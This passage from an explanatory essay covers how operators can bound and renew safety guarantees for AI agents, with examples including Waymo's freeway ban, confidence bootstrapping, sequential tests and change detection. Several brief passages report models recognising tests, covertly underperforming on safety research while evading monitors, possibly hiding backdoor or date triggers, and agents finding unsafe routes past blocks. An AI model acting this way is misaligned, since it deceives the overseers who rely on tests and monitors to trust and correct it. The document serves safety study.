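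Somebody also has to turn the operator's rules into formal conditions. *Soteria* (2026) uses a language model to draft them, and a monitor then blocks any tool call that would break one. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and a valid payment method. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies drafting as the weak point. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a flawless proof about it could hold for years without preventing the failure the operator had in mind.

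Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent does its job safely and correctly either. In one study in the review, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain, so the exact figures may be wrong. They also find that current monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. That is enough for a rule such as I, which each payment either preserves or breaks, but not for a requirement that the agent resolve a dispute fairly over six weeks.

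In the running example, the operator could therefore prove a great deal about large refunds. Proving that personal data is safe is harder, because the software can restrict the agent to the current customer's records but cannot always tell whether the person writing is that customer.

### How deployments break these premises

People adapt to an agent, which can make even a proved limit less effective. Srivastava and Sah argue that customers learn to game chatbots, and that insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years stop using the independent judgement that the company first evaluated the engine against. They give no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If the agent's refund requests are nearly always reasonable, supervisors may start approving them without reading them. Every large refund would still have a supervisor's approval, but this would no longer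 prevent bad refunds.

Nightly resets do not help here because they restore only the agent. Its customers, prices, laws and fraudsters' methods can still change. Srivastava and Sah point out that agents can also change the conditions under which they will later be judged. For example, an agent that pays small claims too readily will attract more of them.

An update breaks the assumption that the process is stationary, and the operator may not know when this happens if another company runs the model. Updates also affect proofs, since an engineer who edits the payment software has to prove again that every step preserves the invariant, even if the change concerns only currencies.

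Relying on a short test also assumes that the test looks the same to the agent as real service, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised OpenAI's replays as tests. Srivastava warns that a model that can detect testing could behave safely during it and harmfully afterwards, and cites studies of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An agent that can recognise a test will not necessarily misbehave later, but the operator can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in service.

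An agent's behaviour may also depend on the date, which it can often infer from its instructions, emails and order records. The reason may be innocent, such as a returns policy that changes in January, or somebody may have planted a trigger during training. A test in June shows only what the agent does when it believes it is June. The operator can run some tests with later dates, but the news, prices and software versions in those tests may still suggest that it is June.

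### Waymo and the freeway closures

The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the longest safety records of any AI system. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. California nevertheless barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026.

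Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier. In May 2026, it paused them after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the state's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It says the construction-zone incidents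 caused no injuries or collisions.

These incidents do not contradict the 82% figure, because entering a closed lane without hitting anyone is not an injury crash and so does not appear in the crash record.

An average over all roads can also hide a weakness on one kind of road. Suppose 5% of the miles were on freeways, the cars were no safer there than human drivers, and human drivers had the same injury-crash rate on both kinds of road. An 86% reduction in injury crashes on city streets would still give an 82% reduction overall. Waymo's staff knew that the roads differed. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, an engineering director says at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and both contributed to the ban a year later.

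Unlike the switching systems in the proof, Waymo's cars showed the problem within the period of the 270-million-mile analysis. They had already entered construction zones in April and May, so anyone counting such entries could have seen it. The assumption that the repair had worked was false. Evidence for that assumption has to come from closures the cars encountered after the repair, because even a million miles without a closure would not test it. Three cars entering the same closure also provide less information than three separate failures, since the cars share software and met the same signs.

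Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reports. Cars encounter school buses and floods on a tiny share of all miles, so even a record of very many miles can contain few tests of how the cars handle them.

The record remains strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the kinds of streets where they have driven most, provided that the software and conditions stay similar. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, as saying that driverless cars remain safer than people but often cannot understand context. The record is weak evidence that the cars will stay out of freeway closures, and the November incidents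 are direct evidence against it.

California's order fits this division. Waymo can continue its street service, but the freeway ban lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the fault. The ban is also easier to enforce than good judgement at a construction site. If the route planner never selects a freeway and the car cannot leave its planned route, the car will not enter a freeway closure, whatever its driving model would have done there.

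## Certificates that expire and are renewed

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways only after they had failed there. A regulator could instead grant permission for a short period from the start and extend it only while the record stays good. For the agent in the running example, several short certificates would replace one for 365 days, each based on all the cases handled so far. The rules for medicines similarly limit how far a shelf life may extend beyond the period covered by the data.

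### How a clean record extends the next stage

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how long each stage may last. In their approach, confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence justifies a small release, safe operation in that release adds confidence, and the added confidence justifies a larger release. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that the evidence supports at the required confidence.

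The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference and needs one number from the assessor, the probability P₀ that the system will never fail in the way the claim describes. If it can fail, it does so at some unknown rate q per case. After n clean cases, the probability that the next m are clean too is

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the method takes the value of q that makes this smallest.

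Suppose the operator is 82% confident before the test that the agent will never commit a serious violation. After 30,000 clean cases, the value of q that most lowers the chance of a clean second month is about 1 in 40,000. An agent with that rate would pass the test 47% of the time, so passing is weak evidence against it, and the agent could easily commit a violation in the second month. For this q, the formula gives the chance of a clean second month as (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.47²)/(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.47), or 95%.

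The worst case depends only on the ratio of m to n. The table shows the initial confidence that Bishop and colleagues require for 95% confidence in a clean next stage, and what that initial confidence would allow after the 30-day test.

| Next stage, as a multiple of the clean record | Initial confidence needed | Length after 30 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 6 days |
| 0.5 | 72% | 15 days |
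| 1 | 82% | 30 days |
| 5 | 92% | 150 days |
| 10 | 93% | 300 days |
| 100 | 95% | 3,000 days |

The test contributes a lot to the confidence in the upper rows, but in the bottom row nearly all of it comes from the prior, as with the strict limits considered earlier.

With 82% initial confidence, each stage can be as long as the whole record before it. The agent's first certificate would cover 30 days of service, the second 60, the third 120, and the fourth the remaining 155 days. A single certificate for the year, at the same 95%, would need initial confidence of about 93%.

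Splitting the year leaves the worst-case chance of at least one violation during the year, as judged on the first day of service, at about 14%. The advantage is that nobody has to approve the eleventh month on evidence from the first. Short stages also limit how far the agent's state can move beyond what anyone has observed. On this schedule, the agent will never have handled more than twice as many cases as the latest review covered, whereas under a one-year certificate it would end with thirteen times as many.

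Growth shortens the horizon. If an operator adds copies of the agent at a steady rate, the total amount of work grows with the square of time. A record of length t then supports a further period h, where (t + h)² = (k + 1)t² and k is the multiple in the table, so

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

For k = 1, five clean months support only about two more. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a pilot fleet of five vehicles that runs for two years without an accident. With k = 5, that record supports ten more years with the fleet at that size. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon at or above 15.4 months.

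The weak point is P₀, because it is hard to defend the belief that software relying on machine learning never fails. Bishop and colleagues find that belief plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as mines, and it might also be plausible for the rule that blocks large refunds. For the rest of the agent's work, the operator could instead claim that the failure rate is tiny. A rate of 1 in 10 million adds only 0.3% to the risk over 30,000 cases, but 3.6% over the year, so this claim works only for the early stages.

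The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, and it cannot restore confidence after a failure. One violation disproves the claim that the agent never commits any, so confidence drops to zero. This is sensible early on, when a failure would be a strong warning, but less so for a service whose stated limit allows 36 violations a year.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with a model trained for long-running tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

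### Reusing evidence when conditions change

A renewal relies on the old record, but conditions may have changed since the agent earned it. Discarding the record wastes evidence, and counting all of it assumes the change made no difference. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for an approach between these two. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without a failure and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

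The worst-case calculation then counts the winter record as a smaller number of summer scenarios. In the example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already done, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot show whether summer is no worse.

Moving from winter to summer is the easy direction. If the agent was tested in a quiet month and the next certificate covers the busiest season, the operator has no reason to assume that conditions will be no worse, and without that assumption the method can't count the earlier test results. The first certificate to cover a busy season should therefore be short, even if the table above allows a longer one.

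The level of detail in the operating record matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred. This missing detail has no effect on the worst-case confidence until the first failure, after which it affects that confidence greatly.

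If an assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's rare errors are all false alarms, one missed danger reduces confidence in the monitor to zero, because a good monitor could hardly have made that error. No amount of clean operation then restores confidence. An assessor whose log records only "one failure", not its type, cannot draw this conclusion and regains 95% confidence after a modest number of clean cases. If the assessor knows the failure was a missed danger but has evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of error, confidence can recover, but in one case this takes about a thousand times as much clean operation as with the vaguer log.

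An assessor with poor data can therefore get an optimistic answer from a method designed to be pessimistic. The agent's log should count unapproved refunds and disclosures of personal data separately, and the renewal calculation should use both counts. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only while neither the software nor its surroundings change significantly.

### Why repeated checks mislead

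Renewing a certificate means checking the record repeatedly, but ordinary statistical tests assume a single check. By the rule of three, an agent whose true violation rate is exactly at the limit of one per 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a single planned test of 30,000 cases.

Suppose the operator keeps testing after a violation. A test planned for 47,400 cases would allow one violation, one planned for 63,000 would allow two, and one planned for 105,000 would allow five. If the operator instead stops the first time the record would pass a test planned at its current length, the chance of wrongly passing the agent by 105,000 cases is about 13%, and it rises to 100% if testing can continue indefinitely.

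Repeated checks also cause false alarms. An operator who checks each month separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

A confidence sequence avoids both problems. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the analyst can check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

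*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible looks. The nth look gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval around the observed average is then

± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n).

After 30,000 cases, this gives a margin of ±2.0 percentage points, compared with ±0.8 for the same kind of bound when the results are checked only once, at a planned point. Both margins are far too wide for tracking serious violations, but the method could track a common error such as forgotten instructions.

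For rare failures, a sequence of bets works better. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's violation rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher. Each clean case increases the money by 0.009%, and each violation takes away nine-tenths of it. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends this inequality as a basis for continuous monitoring.

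An agent without violations reaches $20 after about 33,300 cases, only 3,300 more than the rule of three requires. For each violation, the agent needs about 25,600 more clean cases. This method suits a limit that allows some violations, because a violation delays renewal but doesn't make it impossible.

The operator can reverse the bet to watch for deterioration, so that each violation multiplies the money by ten and each clean case reduces it by 0.09%. If the money reaches $20, that is evidence that the violation rate has risen above the limit. A clean month leaves almost nothing in the bet, so the operator has to start new bets regularly and divide the first dollar among them.

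*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses bets to set an upper limit on the probability of failures that testers have not seen yet. The method updates this limit after each randomly drawn input, and testers can stop as soon as it is low enough.

None of these methods predicts a change, so the monitoring has to continue after the agent has passed.

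### Detecting silent changes

An operator who rents a model may not know when its supplier alters it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes from outside. The program sends a fixed set of prompts to the model many times, 800 requests in all, and keeps the first word or word fragment of each answer. It converts these into vectors and measures how far they lie from an earlier set. To test whether the distance could be chance, it pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the random halves lie at least as far apart. It combines the evidence from successive fingerprints using betting methods like those above.

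In tests on self-hosted models, the program detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly fingerprint. Detecting a small change in the randomness setting took 18 fingerprints. There were no false alarms. In November 2025, the program detected a change in nearly every fingerprint of one model at the hosting company DeepInfra, but none in the same model at Moonshot, its developer. In December, another host, Parasail, confirmed a change the program had flagged. A machine had failed, and the company had switched hardware suppliers.

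A fingerprint shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. New hardware may alter first words without changing the violation rate. A change that affects only refund disputes might not alter the fingerprint. The fixed prompts also bypass the agent's notes, so they cannot detect drift in its memory. The operator could send a second set of prompts through the whole agent, with a copy of its current notes.

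Forecasts can also adjust to changes. A conformal interval takes its width from the method's own past errors, so an 80% interval is wide enough to have covered about 80% of them. An adaptive interval widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a success. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, ICML 2026) applied adaptive intervals to hourly quality scores for 50 agents. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the 80% intervals contained the true score 80.4% of the time on average, and between 72% and 90% of the time for nine agents in ten. The intervals widened by 35% after an agent's developer released a new version, then narrowed again.

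Widening intervals are a good way to show that a forecast has become less certain, and an operator could shorten the next certificate whenever they widen. But the forecasts are for only one day ahead, and the intervals widen only after errors have occurred.

Monitoring also works only if someone recognises the failure. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Some harms involve no single bad answer to catch. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicion that other people cannot be trusted. A reviewer might approve every reply while the user finds it increasingly hard to consider another view. They offer this as a possibility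 to investigate, without showing that it happens. To detect it, an operator would have to track how users change over time as well as check individual replies.

### What the rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), already requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

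These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were running late. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws. An agent that only answers customers and pays refunds probably falls outside both groups.

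Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count. Certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and renewal requires a reassessment. The evidence in the running example supports only 30 days, much less than these terms, so in practice most of the protection has to come from monitoring.

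The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices plan updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has reviewed the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable.

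Both systems work best for deliberate changes. A manufacturer can describe next year's retraining in advance, but nobody decides what the agent in the running example will write in its notes on day 200. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that systems that learn after release, including those that learn only through their context or stored memory, need a different kind of evaluation. They propose studying the paths such a system's behaviour can take, because testing it after every step is impossible when it learns separately from each user.

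Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals, they would switch off each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies. They would use the results to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy's behaviour will develop, given its current state and upcoming inputs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two problems that could defeat this. Two copies of a system that start almost alike may diverge quickly, as weather forecasts do, and prediction then fails beyond a certain time. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may reach only the good ones. Testing can prove that the first problem exists by finding a single pair of diverging copies, but it cannot rule the problem out, however many copies stay close together. The researchers suggest designing systems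 to stop accumulating experience once prediction becomes unreliable, and to pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer track them.

The proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues could fill in what the legal rules leave open. A change plan for the agent could specify how large its memory may grow and what range of behaviour the simulations found, and require a new assessment if the agent leaves that range. They leave the connection with regulation to future work and have not yet built the monitors for systems with long-term memory.

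### What the certificate should state

An outsider must be able to tell from an expiring certificate whether it still applies on any given day. The table shows what the agent's first certificate might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | A refund above the limit without a supervisor's approval, or disclosure of another customer's personal data |
| Exposure tested | 30,000 cases in 30 days, one copy, no violations of either kind; the share of planted violations that reviewers found |
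| Horizon | The next 30,000 cases or 30 days, whichever ends first |
| Confidence | 82% before the test that the agent never fails in this way; 95% after it that the next stage will be clean |
| Conditions | Named versions of the model, instructions and tools; where the rules are kept; which model writes the summaries; the kinds of request covered |
| Events that void it | Any violation; an unplanned change to the listed versions; a changed fingerprint that nobody has explained; a new kind of request above a stated share; missing transcripts |
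| Renewal date | Day 25 of service, using all cases up to then |

The renewal date comes before the end of the horizon because reviewers need time to read the transcripts. If they have not finished by day 30, the certificate should lapse and human staff should take over the refunds again, because a late review would otherwise extend the claim without evidence.

The list of events that void a certificate must also be realistic. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks and each update voids the certificate, no certificate will last more than two weeks. The operator would then have to obtain a fixed version of the model, or agree in advance on a short test that each update must pass.

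### Harm that nobody can undo

After a failure, renewal helps only if there is still something to protect. When an agent has disclosed a customer's medical history, cancelling its certificate protects other customers but not that one. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a set of slides, makes this objection to driverless cars. It calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe and concludes that releasing the cars in phases will not fix that.

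The objection is right about what bootstrapping can do. Bishop and colleagues describe a small test fleet for which the decision-maker requires 90% confidence of no accident. The fleet starts with one car, and each month without an accident allows more cars. The method keeps the risk within the agreed 10%, but it cannot determine whether 10% is acceptable, and the pedestrians who share that risk have not agreed to it. If a failure must not happen even once, the first stage needs nearly as much confidence as the whole deployment, and that confidence has to come from evidence other than operating experience.

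Operators can make some irreversible actions reversible. If the payment software holds every large refund for a day, a reviewer can cancel a bad one before the money leaves. A disclosure can't be undone once the customer has read the message, so the software has to keep other customers' records out of the agent's reach. An expiring certificate then suits the remaining failures, which the operator can notice and repair within one stage. If an agent could cause a catastrophe in a single action and nothing outside the model can block or delay that action, a shorter certificate gives the agent fewer chances to take it, but the agent could still take it before the first renewal.
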